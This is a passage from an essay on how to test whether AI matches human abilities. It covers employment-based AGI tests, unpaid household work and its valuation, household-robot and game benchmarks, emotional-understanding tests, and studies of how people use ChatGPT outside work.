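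One solution is to run each trial twice, first in a workplace that the developers have prepared and then in one they have never seen. For example, a warehouse robot might pick 98 percent of items correctly from its usual shelves, where every box has a printed code, but 55 percent in a warehouse without codes. An owner who plans to print codes anyway needs the first figure. The second is better evidence of what the robot can do by itself, and the difference between the two measures how much the preparation helps.

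### Many specialists or one teachable system

A company could also pass an employment test with a separate machine for each job. Muehlhauser imagined a "Kludge AI" that joined many of the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He noted that people are also far better at a few things than at everything else. Unlike them, the Kludge AI might not be able to use what it had learned in one field to help it in another.

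A system could contain a separate narrow program for every occupation on the list. It would look like one machine from the outside, because another simple program could pass each request to the right one. The system would have all the abilities that the jobs test, but it might be unable to do a new job when one appeared.

In the abstract that *Generative AI vs. AGI* quotes, Nilsson rejects special-purpose systems as a route to human-level AI and favors "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. In his 2008 lecture, he asked whether some combination of separate skills, such as playing games, proving theorems and recognizing speech, would add up to human-level AI. He listed educating a simple, childlike program as another approach, and told the students they would have to wait and see which approach would succeed.

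Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialized AI is a better goal than general AI, because a system that puts all its resources into one task can usually do it better than a system that spreads them over many. They also argue that people are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive, rather than generalists. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays far worse than a good chess program.

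This is a fair objection to the word "general," but it doesn't make a set of specialists proof of human-level intelligence, because coverage compares a machine with human abilities, whether or not those abilities are general in some absolute sense. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them. They prefer definitions based on learning because these give testers a clear measure, how quickly a system adapts to a new task. Nilsson wanted a system that can learn, but the score he proposed counts only what machines can already do.

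The cost of a specialist system per worker also depends on the size of the occupation. If building one costs $50 million, the cost is about $12.50 for each of America's four million home health and personal care aides, but more than $25,000 for each of its geographers. Developers therefore have very little reason to build specialists for small occupations. This makes success in a small occupation better evidence that a system is teachable, which is an argument for Nilsson's practice of counting every job equally.

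### What a test of teachability would add

Training a system for randomly drawn jobs would reveal whether it is only a set of specialists. To test properly for Nilsson's teachable system, the tester also has to separate what the system learns during training from the knowledge it already had.

The simplest way to find out whether people can teach a system a job is to test it both before and after training. Suppose system A handles 85 percent of a dispatcher's calls acceptably before any training and 87 percent after a week, while system B goes from 20 percent to 85 percent. A is slightly better at the job, but only B's scores are evidence that people can teach it one. Goldfeder and colleagues quote a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet that includes this idea. It measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience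 it needed.

A language model has probably been trained on text about nearly every occupation in O*NET. To test whether it can learn a new job, the tester would need work with unfamiliar rules, such as one firm's unusual filing system or an occupation that has only just appeared. An ordinary supervisor should teach the model, using the manuals, demonstrations and corrections that a human beginner would get. If the developers could write new code for the job, they would be building another specialized system instead of testing whether the model can learn.

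The tester should then record how many hours and corrections the system needed to learn the job, and teach it a second, related job. The system should learn the second job faster, just as a paralegal who has learned one court's procedures should learn another's faster. The tester should then retest it on the first job, because neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones.

Over several months, this would also test the fourth ability in the three-job example. It would be too slow and expensive to do for 1,500 occupations, but a random sample of 30 would give a rough estimate of how many of the 1,500 the system could learn.

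### Do abilities come bundled?

Defenders of the employment test can reply that a machine able to do a wide range of jobs probably has other abilities too. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, an October 2025 blog post by 4 gravitons, makes a version of this reply to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology. Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Vallor thinks general intelligence doesn't correspond to anything real, so scientists do better to study particular capabilities.

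The post largely agrees with Vallor about the science but argues that AGI makes sense as a product. It compares AGI to the word processor. Word processing involves many separate capabilities, and people still do some of it, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed what secretaries do. One technology could similarly take over enough mental work to make human intelligence uneconomic, because many intellectual tasks "seem to come bundled together."

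4 gravitons makes this claim about products and explicitly does not rely on a scientific general intelligence. But if tasks do come bundled, success at many jobs is also evidence about abilities that the tester hasn't checked. This evidence is stronger when the jobs differ more. Suppose a general system is twice as likely as a set of specialists to succeed at a job its developers did not know about in advance. Ten successes at unrelated jobs would then be 1,024 times as likely from the general system. If all ten were similar desk jobs, the last nine would add little evidence, and the figure might not be much more than 2.

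GDPval gives the reply some support. GPT-5.5 got its high score there without a separate version for each occupation, which would be hard to explain if every kind of office work needed its own ability.

Older AI gives reason for caution about assuming that a system with one ability also has another, even if the two often occur together in people. Computers beat the best chess players in the late 1990s, but, as the OECD chapter points out, matching people at Go, a seemingly similar game, took about 20 more years and a completely different approach.

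Improvement on many tasks at once doesn't prove that an AI has a general ability. In MIRI's article, Muehlhauser pointed out that the Kludge AI would get better at many narrow tasks if its makers gave it more hardware. Its scores would rise together, much as people's scores on different mental tests tend to, but it would still be a collection of separate programs.

Within computer work, too, an AI can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. The same model did badly on the Remote Labor Index, where many projects require an agent to check its own visual work. People who can write a good report about a bathroom renovation can usually also see that a drawing has the door opening into the bath. A tester needs evidence that two abilities go together in machines before inferring one from the other.

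## Unpaid housework, care and volunteering

A parent who cooks dinner, washes up and puts two children to bed has done several hours of work that isn't on any list of jobs. A test that included this work would be broader than Nilsson's.

Unpaid work is housework, care and volunteering that produce something useful. The lack of pay distinguishes it from employment, but it is harder to distinguish from leisure, because many people garden, bake or fish for pleasure and still produce food, as paid workers do.

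### The third-person criterion

Statisticians still identify unpaid work with a rule that the economist Margaret Reid set out in *Economics of Household Production* (1934), which economists call the third-person (or third-party) criterion. An unpaid activity is work if the household could pay someone else to do it instead, whether or not anyone enjoys it. Growing tomatoes is therefore work, and watching television is not.

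Cooking passes because a household can hire a cook or order a meal, but eating fails because one person can't eat for another.

Reading a bedtime story is less clear. A babysitter could read the same story, so the reading counts as childcare. But the parent may be reading mainly to spend time with the child, which a babysitter can't do for them. The criterion applies to whole activities, so the full half hour of reading counts as work even if a babysitter could replace only part of what the parent does.

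Visiting a friend doesn't count as work, because if you paid a stranger to go in your place, you wouldn't have seen your friend. A volunteer who visits a lonely pensioner for a charity is working, because the charity could hire a companion instead, even though both visits might consist of tea and an hour's conversation. If the volunteer and the pensioner become friends over the years, the visits gradually become something nobody else could do.

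Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that the rule makes the market the standard for judging non-market activities. The objection has some force, since it is easier to imagine hiring someone for a task if people already sell that service. Reid partly allowed for this by asking whether a household could delegate the activity if its income and the local market permitted. Looking after a toddler is therefore work even in a village with no nursery. The rule is less helpful for activities like comforting a grieving sister, because a counselor can comfort her but not as a sibling would.

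The criterion is useful for a test of AI because, if one person can take over a task from another, it makes sense to ask whether a machine could too.

### Jobs, other work and GDP

Until 2013, official labor statistics had no general definition of work that covered both paid and unpaid activities. That year the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets the standards for such statistics, adopted one. It defines work as producing goods or providing services, for other people or for one's own use. SabrangIndia, an Indian news site, notes that the definition excludes activities that fail the third-person criterion, meaning those that nobody else could do on a person's behalf.

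According to a United Nations summary, the conference divided work into five forms and narrowed employment to "work for pay or profit." People who farm mainly to feed their own families therefore stopped counting as employed, although their work hadn't changed. In a country with many such farmers, a list of paid jobs now leaves out much of the work people do.

The table splits production for one's own use, one of the five forms of work, into goods and services because national accounts treat them differently. The last column follows *Forms of Work*, a guide from CIS-Stat, the statistical office of the Commonwealth of Independent States.

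| Form of work | Example | Within the limits of GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Cleaning hotel rooms for a wage | Yes |
| Producing goods for own use | Growing vegetables for the family | Yes |
| Providing services for own use | Cooking the vegetables | No |
| Unpaid trainee work | An unpaid internship | Yes |
| Volunteer work | Serving at a food bank, driving a neighbor to the hospital | Partly |
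| Other work | Unpaid work that a court orders | Yes |

OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists meals, childcare, cleaning and repairs among the unpaid services that GDP leaves out, but GDP does include the wages of domestic staff. If two neighbors stopped cleaning their own houses and paid each other to do it instead, GDP would rise and both would have jobs, even though the houses would be no cleaner and the work would take the same abilities.

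National accountants leave these services out for practical reasons. Households don't sell them, so there are no prices to record, and the work has little direct effect on markets. If it also counted as employment, nearly every adult would be employed, and unemployment figures would no longer be useful.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, keeps unpaid household services out of GDP but adds a chapter on well-being. A draft of that chapter, the UN Statistics Division's *Measuring well-being*, describes extended accounts for these services that countries can publish beside the main ones. The accounts divide the work into seven services: childcare, adult care, nutrition (mostly cooking), transport, household management, housework and shopping. A tester who wants to add unpaid work to a list of jobs could start with these seven.

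### How much unpaid work people do

In 2025 Americans spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities such as cooking and cleaning, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau counts childcare separately, and parents averaged 1.36 hours a day looking after children at home. Employed people averaged 5.02 hours of paid work a day, counting weekends and holidays, or about 35 hours a week. Leisure and sports took 5.16 hours of the average person's day.

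The share is larger in a British figure that includes care. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in the UK aged 15 to 64 spend about 43 percent of their work and study time on unpaid domestic work.

*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) provides the most detailed American estimates of the monetary value of household production. Households produced services worth about $5.6 trillion in 2024. If official totals included these services, they would make up 16 percent of GDP and 30 percent of consumer spending. The second share is larger because households produce only things that people consume, while GDP also includes investment and government services.

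In Bridgman's accounts, households produce 67 percent of what Americans consume in the category that includes restaurants and home cooking, but only 16 percent in education, health and social care. Measured by value, paid workers therefore do most of the teaching and caring, and a test limited to jobs leaves out a larger share of cooking than of care.

### Two prices for the same hour

Nobody pays for these hours, so statisticians have to choose how to value them. One method uses the replacement wage, which is what the household would pay someone to do the task. The other uses the lost wage, which is what the person could have earned in that time at their own job. If a lawyer who earns $80 an hour spends an hour scrubbing the bath, and a cleaner would charge $16, the same cleaning is worth $16 by the first method and $80 by the second.

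The choice of wage makes a large difference to national totals. Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* values unpaid household work in 2019 at C$581.6 billion, or 25.2 percent of GDP, using the replacement wage. Using the lost wage before tax, the same hours are worth C$860.2 billion, or 37.2 percent of GDP.

The valuation method also affects women's share of the total value. Canadian women did 60.1 percent of the unpaid hours in 2019. Statistics Canada's *Women's share of unpaid household work, 2015 and 2019* puts their share of the value at 58.7 percent by the replacement wage and 56.9 percent by the lost wage. Women earn less than men on average, so the lost-wage method values an hour of their cooking less than an hour of men's.

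Suppose each worker in the economy of 100 workers does 35 hours of paid work and 35 hours of unpaid work a week, for a total of 7,000 hours. A system that can do only the programmers' and lawyers' jobs covers the paid hours of 25 workers, which is 875 hours, or 12.5 percent of the total. The same system covered 57 percent when measured by wages alone.

| What the tester counts | Share the system covers |
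|---|---|
| Wages only | 57% |
| Wages, plus unpaid work at a cleaner's wage | 38% |
| Wages, plus unpaid work at each worker's own wage | 29% |
| Paid and unpaid hours | 12.5% |

Thirty-five unpaid hours is a high assumption. The British ratio would give about 26, and the system would then cover 14 percent of all hours instead of 12.5 percent.

The rival system, which cleans, cares and drives, gains from the wider scope because it can do the same work at home. Cleaning, care and transport make up about half the value of American household production. If they also account for half the unpaid hours in the invented economy, the rival covers 4,375 of the 7,000 hours, or 62.5 percent, up from 43 percent when the tester counts only wages.

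Hours are the best unit for measuring how much of people's work a machine can do, since they don't depend on anyone's pay. However, they count a slow cook's work more than a quick one's. The replacement wage is better for estimating what a household would save. The lost wage is useful for studying a worker's choices, such as whether to take on more paid hours, but it is a poor measure of how difficult it is to scrub a bath.

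### What experts expected in 2021

Economists have published many forecasts of which jobs will be automated, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first numerical ones for unpaid domestic work. Between September 2020 and June 2021, they surveyed 65 AI experts from universities, corporate research and business in the UK and Japan. For each of 17 tasks, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people then spent on it "can be automated" in five and in ten years.

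The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. Those with the highest and lowest estimates also explained their reasons to the others. Of the 65 experts, 57 changed at least one answer, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together.

On average, the experts expected machines to be able to save 27 percent of the time within five years and 39 percent within ten. The average gives each task equal weight, however much time people spend on it. These are some of the ten-year estimates:

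| Task | Time that machines could save within ten years |
|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59% |
| Dish washing | 47% |
| Cooking | 46% |
| Teaching a child | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 35% |
| Interacting with a child | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 21% |
| All housework | 44% |
| All care | 28% |

The gap between 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care is partly a forecast about adoption, so it may not mean that care is harder for machines. The experts were told to consider only what was technically feasible, but their written reasons mostly concerned other things, such as a child's development, privacy and whether parents would accept a machine. One called a task "the very last thing society will ever accept" from an automated service. The answers don't show how much of the gap reflects expected adoption.

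Forecasts also varied with the experts' backgrounds. Male British experts expected machines to save 46 percent of the time spent on these tasks within ten years, while male Japanese experts expected 35 percent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in such careers had done very little housework and so saw little demand for machines to do it. Individual experts' forecasts, averaged over all the tasks, ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

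These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because the experts made them before ChatGPT existed and the five-year period has ended. Time-use surveys measure adoption, so only trials of the machines can show whether the experts were right.

### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can go into an ordinary American home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. The machine would have to find the kitchen, recognize the coffee maker, work out the buttons, and look for coffee and a clean mug in cupboards that every family arranges differently. MIRI's 2013 article listed this coffee test among its possible definitions of AGI.

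Most adults could make coffee in most unfamiliar homes, though nobody would hire them to do it. For a robot, the unfamiliar house is what makes the test difficult, so a vending machine doesn't pass, and neither does a robot that makes excellent coffee in a kitchen its engineers have mapped. But coffee is only one chore, and a company could spend years building a robot that finds coffee makers in strange kitchens and does nothing else.

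### A hundred chores in simulation

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford, covers far more chores, though in a simulator rather than real homes. Its yearly competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, had 100 household tasks in seven simulated scenes in 2026. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. The simulated robot has wheels, two arms, a camera on its head and one on each wrist. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot is allowed 1.5 times the average time people took when they operated it by remote control.

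An attempt succeeds fully only if the robot meets every goal, for example if all the books are in the box and the box is on the shelf. Otherwise the robot gets partial credit for the share of goals it met, and this partial-credit score decides the ranking.

The winning system in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4 percent of its attempts, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 winner, a team called The North Star, completed 48.2 percent, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 2026 tasks were new, but easier tasks don't explain the rise, because results also improved on the 50 tasks from 2025. On the public versions of those tasks, He and colleagues' second-placed system completed 38.1 percent of attempts. The 2025 winner completed 11.2 percent, even though it was allowed more time.

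Similar-sounding chores can differ greatly in difficulty for a robot. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a robot cleaned up broken glass in 8 of 10 attempts but never finished cleaning up a desk, although it achieved nearly half of the desk task's goals on average.

Some of the best results on the harder chores came from a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra. Larchenko and colleagues trained their own robot model on all 100 tasks, but used Astra to control the robot in 14 tasks where Astra had done better in trials. Astra practiced on training versions of each task, then began every attempt from a saved copy of its practice session. It averaged a partial-credit score of 0.639 on the 14 tasks, against 0.108 for the robot model. The gap would be smaller on the full set, because these tasks were chosen for Astra's better performance.

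Another group, whose work He and colleagues summarize, had Astra attempt all 100 tasks once each, and it succeeded in 37 percent of them. Preparing for a task and carrying it out took more than 400 minutes on average, which is far too slow for a kitchen, while people operating the robot needed about six. But OpenAI didn't build Astra as a household robot, so its successes are some evidence that abilities learned elsewhere can help with housework.

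BEHAVIOR is still much easier than a real home in two respects. Competitors receive 200 human demonstrations of every task, so their systems can practice the exact chores in the test, which Wozniak's test would not allow. The simulated houses also have no residents, so the robot never has to work around a toddler, and the benchmark covers housework but not care, such as washing, feeding or comforting someone.

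### Whether paid jobs already test these abilities

Cleaners, cooks and carers do similar work for pay, so a test of all jobs might already cover every ability that unpaid work requires. The third-person criterion supports this objection, because it counts an activity as unpaid work only if a household could hire someone to do it, so every unpaid task has at least a possible paid version. Nilsson's sample includes a housekeeping cleaner, a dishwasher and a home health aide, and Bridgman matched all seven household services to industries that sell something similar.

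Volunteering supports the objection too. Many American towns rely on volunteer firefighters, who need the same abilities as paid crews. Adding them to a test that already includes firefighters would change how much the job counts, but not what the machine must be able to do.

Paid housework and care are more standardized than the unpaid kind. A hotel cleaner makes the same bed in 14 rooms and puts everything back where the hotel wants it. Someone tidying their own home has to know which drawing on the floor is a present for Grandma and which is scrap, and that Grandpa's pills stay beside the kettle because he forgets them otherwise. People learn such things by living in one household for years, and hardly anyone writes them down.

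Household management is especially hard to find on a list of jobs. It includes noticing that a child's shoes no longer fit, remembering a school trip and realizing that the trip clashes with a dentist appointment. Bridgman's accounts count gardening as part of this service, which makes up 18 percent of the value of household production. A few rich families hire a household manager, but most people who do this work have never been paid for it.

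The reply is weaker for care. Some paid carers, such as nannies and home health aides, also stay with one family for years and know it very well. A year-long trial of a machine as a home health aide would therefore cover much of what an unpaid carer knows.

A test of all jobs therefore misses few abilities by leaving out unpaid work, as long as some of its trials last for months. A test limited to computer jobs misses many more, because it also leaves out paid cleaners, cooks and carers, who use much the same abilities as people doing this work at home. In either case, the score covers a much smaller share of human work than it seems to.

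Including unpaid work creates a problem because no employer decides what is acceptable. Someone can cook badly for their family for forty years and still keep doing it. One possible standard, based on the third-person criterion, is whether the household would keep paying a stranger who did the work equally well. Many families would apply that standard to a machine even though they don't apply it to family members.

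A tester could also directly measure how much a system learns about one household. The system would work in a family's home for six months, then an identical copy with no memory of the family would replace it for a week. If the family had to correct the experienced system 4 times a week and the new copy 30 times, the difference would show how much the system had learned about them. If both needed 30 corrections, the system would have been working like a hotel cleaner, without using any knowledge of the particular family.

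## Human capacities outside work of any kind

When the paid and unpaid work is done, people see friends, play games, write songs nobody asked for, worry about whether they treated someone badly, and decide what to do with the rest of their lives. None of this is work under the third-person criterion, because hiring somebody else to do it would defeat the purpose. A test could still cover some of it, but the tester first has to separate three cases:

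- Some jobs use the same ability. A friend and a marriage counselor both need to understand emotions.
- People have the ability, but employers rarely pay for it. Picking up a new party game in two minutes is an example.
- It is a relationship or a status, such as being someone's parent, and not an ability at all.

A tester can measure only abilities, but most activities outside work also involve a relationship or a status.

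| Activity | Ability some jobs also use | Ability jobs rarely use | Relationship or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Noticing that someone is upset | Keeping a joke going for twenty years | Being the friend who was there at the time |
| Play | Reacting quickly | Inventing a game with whatever is lying around | Being on your sister's team |
| Art for its own sake | Drawing a hand accurately | Choosing a subject with no client in mind | Being the person whose grief the poem describes |
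| Moral reflection | Applying a rule to a case | Admitting to yourself that you were wrong | Being the one who owes the apology |
| Running one's own life | Keeping to a budget | Working out what you want | Being the person whose life it is |

### Relationships that no test can award

No level of performance could make a machine someone's mother. A woman who adopts a child becomes his mother through a legal decision and the years that follow, regardless of how well she reads bedtime stories.

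The third-person criterion can also separate an ability from a relationship. A kind stranger can clean a boy's cut knee and calm him down, so a test should cover the ability to calm a hurt child. But if the boy wants his mother in the audience at his school play, only she can satisfy that wish, so the test should not score it. Similarly, a test can cover a juror's judgment but ignore the rule that jurors must be human.

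Friendship is harder to classify because some people already treat chatbots as friends. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites research in which users of companion apps formed lasting relationships with the apps and grieved when they lost them. The grief shows how much the relationship meant to the user, but not that it was mutual.

People disagree about whether a friend has to care about you or only act like it, and testers can't settle this by measuring performance. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) argue for defining AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it, so they don't require consciousness or feelings. By that rule, a machine could get full marks for doing everything a good friend does without anyone knowing whether it cared.

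### A fair test of emotional understanding

Employers pay for emotional understanding in counselors, nurses and salespeople, so a test of all jobs already covers much of it. GDPval doesn't, because it leaves out tasks that require communication between people.

AI models do well on written tests of emotional understanding. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro in which leading models outperformed people on five tests of emotional intelligence. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored above the typical person on a test of predicting what somebody would probably feel in a given situation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were uneven at recognizing emotions from faces.

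A written test of emotional intelligence might describe a worker whose unwanted transfer has just been canceled and ask what the worker feels. The right answer would be "relief," and the question supplies all the relevant facts. A friend has to notice that something is wrong even when the other person insists that everything is fine, and then has to think of something to say. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) separates perception, cognition and interaction, and a written question like this one tests mainly cognition.

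The psychologist William Ickes developed a method that comes closer to real life. Adapted for a machine, it could work like this:

1. Two friends talk for ten minutes on camera.
2. Each of them watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down.
3. A machine, a stranger and another friend of theirs watch the same recording and guess what each person was thinking at those moments.
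4. Graders who don't know who made each guess compare it with what the person wrote.

The machine and the stranger have the same information, so comparing them is fair. The other friend also knows years of history, so the tester should give the machine some of it before comparing the two, such as old messages that everyone involved agrees to share. In a second round, each guesser could write a reply, and the person could choose, without knowing who wrote each one, the reply they would most like to receive.

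### A fair test of play

Few people play games for a living, but Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GameStore* that games are a good test of general intelligence, because people design them as miniature versions of real activities and playing them draws on nearly every human skill.

The researchers took 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and from Steam, an online store for computer games, and had an AI model write a new version of each, which people then helped to correct. Using new versions reduces the risk that a model has seen the game in training. Each of 106 people played ten games once, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models got the same two minutes of playing time, but the game paused every second while the model decided what to do, so that slow models wouldn't lose simply because they were slow. With these pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as the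 people.

The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median person's score. That figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together instead of adding them, so very low scores on some games pull it down sharply. For example, a model that got 20 percent of the human score on 70 games and 1 percent on the other 30 would score about 8 percent overall. In the actual results, models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, scored well below people on most of the rest, and beat the median person on a few easy ones. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

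The study tested seven models, none more recent than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models may well do better. But when the study came out in February 2026, leading models could already match experts at most of GDPval's office tasks, yet they still played casual games far worse than ordinary adults. A test of office work therefore missed some abilities that ordinary adults have.

The games also leave out much of play. The researchers kept only games that people can play within a few minutes, that give a numerical score and that need little specialist knowledge. These criteria exclude poker, as well as pretend play, such as pretending with a four-year-old that a banana is a telephone. People in the study rated the games 52 out of 100 for fun on average, but a tester has no reason to ask an AI for its rating, because enjoying a game isn't an ability.

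### Moral reflection and running a life

A tester can assess moral reflection, which has no answer key, by checking how a system handles reasons. The tester can present pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as whether the person who broke a promise is called Anna or Ahmed, and see whether the verdict changes. The tester can also challenge the verdict, once with a good argument and once by simply insisting that it is wrong. A thoughtful person should be more willing to change the verdict in response to the argument. People should take the same test, since many of them would also give in to insistence.

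A machine has no job or marriage, so a tester can't see how well it runs its own life. The closest substitute is to test its judgment about other people's lives. Testers could randomly assign volunteers facing a difficult decision to get advice from either a machine or a sensible adult, then ask them six months later how things had gone. The economist Steven Levitt showed that experiments with major decisions are possible by having thousands of undecided people toss a virtual coin over choices such as whether to quit a job, and later asking them how happy they were.

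Such a trial would measure the ability to give advice, which is already part of a life coach's job. Deciding what you want for yourself is different, because part of what makes the decision right is that you made it.

### What books and films capture

Morris and colleagues like the focus of OpenAI's charter on what systems can do, and they see economic value as a possible measure. But they point out that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as those involving artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value.

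Morris and colleagues also reply to their own objection, suggesting that economic measures could capture creativity and emotional intelligence indirectly. Creativity can produce books and films that people pay for, and emotional intelligence might help someone become a successful chief executive. Morris and colleagues leave open whether economic value captures the full range of intelligence.

Their reply shows that these abilities can earn money, but a tester also needs earnings to reflect how much ability someone has. A novel in English could earn a hundred times as much as an equally good one in Icelandic, a language with fewer than 400,000 speakers, even if the two authors are equally creative. A chief executive's pay is even harder to interpret, because a company can do well through luck or a good product even if its boss doesn't understand people. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in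 *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that prices reflect scarcity, property rights and market power, not the total value of what people get. If AI made good stories almost free, readers would still enjoy them as much as before.

Morris and colleagues propose choosing test tasks that people value in real life, including for social or artistic reasons. Writing a wedding speech would be a suitable task. A machine and the groom's brother could each write one from the same notes, and relatives could choose between the speeches without knowing who wrote which. Even if they chose the machine's speech, they might still want to hear the brother's. Ruan similarly distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing human roles that people value.

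### Economic value and cognition come apart

Aguilera Briones criticizes economic definitions on more basic grounds, arguing that "economic value is not a cognitive property." He says a system can displace workers because of cost and scale rather than because it matches human thought, and that it can match human thought in areas with no labor market.

Film soundtracks, like hotel check-in kiosks, displaced workers without matching their abilities. In the 1920s, thousands of musicians earned a living by accompanying silent films. Sound films put most of them out of work within a few years. A soundtrack let one orchestra's recorded performance play in many cinemas at once, but it couldn't read music or follow a conductor.

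This is a strong objection to measuring intelligence by displaced wages, but a weaker one to Nilsson's test of whether a machine can do the job. A pianist could accompany a film she had never seen, but a soundtrack recorded for another film could not, so a tester could quickly tell them apart by bringing a new film.

Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems but published only about ten in her lifetime. A machine with her talent would have shown a remarkable human ability while earning almost nothing from it.

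A defender of economic definitions could correctly answer that nearly everything has a market somewhere. Shoji Morimoto, for instance, has made a living in Tokyo by keeping strangers company while doing almost nothing. But markets this small rarely get their own occupation in official lists, and they appear and disappear while the ability stays the same. Hardly anyone could earn a living by playing video games in 1975, and some people can now. If economic value measured cognition, quick reactions and planning in a game would have become more intelligent when sponsors started paying players.

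Aguilera Briones's criticism therefore succeeds in both directions, though more completely against measures of market effect than against tests of whether machines can do jobs. He also gives the best defense of the economic definition, which is that AGI matters to society largely because of its effects on work. He accepts labor substitution as a reasonable basis for forecasting effects on jobs, but rejects presenting it as a direct measurement of cognition without further argument.

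### How people already use AI outside work

Most requests to ChatGPT are unrelated to a job. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the largest study. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model labeled each message by purpose and topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher read the messages. The team checked the labels against human judgments on a separate set of public conversations.

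The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew eightfold. Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing were the three main topics and together made up nearly 80 percent of all messages.

"Non-work" in this study means outside employment, so it includes homework, recipes and household repairs. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10 percent of all messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent, and games and role play 0.4 percent. Most non-work use is therefore for studying, everyday questions and unpaid work, and only a small part clearly concerns friendship, play or reflection.

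In October 2026 OpenAI extended the data to September of that year. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports these changes:

| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to work | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

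The latest non-work share is lower than the 73 percent in the earlier study, but the two figures aren't comparable. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample and recalculated the earlier months. Within the new series, the non-work share has grown. Some of that growth may come from work moving to business accounts and to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out both, so it probably understates work use.

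Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan agreed to share. They counted coursework separately from personal use, which OpenAI's work measure doesn't do. Personal use still made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations, depending on the country. The participants did paid online tasks and many were students, so they don't represent their countries. Office workers would probably use ChatGPT more for work.

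The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections grew from a few percent to about a fifth in every country. Existing users became more expressive over time, so new users don't account for all of the growth. One researcher read 100 of these conversations from each country and found that people rarely just vented. In one, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there.

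### What usage shows about ability

These figures show that people want help outside their jobs and find AI useful enough to keep using it, but not that it gives good advice or understands anyone. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. People may also choose a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour, advantages that aren't signs of emotional understanding.

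Chatterji and colleagues also estimated user satisfaction by having a model look for approval or complaint in the user's next message. Self-expression did best, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. But a user learns within minutes that code doesn't run, while someone who gets bad advice about a marriage may thank the chatbot and discover the mistake a year later. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their data can't show whether the health and study answers people received were accurate.

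Low usage is no better as evidence that AI can't do something. Games and role play made up only 0.4 percent of messages, but people may prefer to play with friends or with software built for games.

### A test that can never be finished

One objection to testing everything people value is that the test would never end, because people will always invent new games, hobbies and kinds of art. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, and they recommend a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding new tasks.

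Testers can sample from an endless set of activities, just as they can sample occupations. If a system passes 90 of 100 randomly chosen activities, its true pass rate is probably between about 83 and 94 percent, whether the full set contains thousands of activities or is endless. Ying and colleagues can make a new game in about half an hour, so they can keep sampling new ones.

Choosing what to sample from is harder, because no catalog lists friendship and moral reflection the way O*NET lists jobs and app stores list games. A tester could draw activities from time-use diaries, but if each hour counted equally, watching television would get the most weight, since it takes up about half of American leisure time. Weighting activities by how much people value them would avoid this, but someone would have to decide whom to ask.

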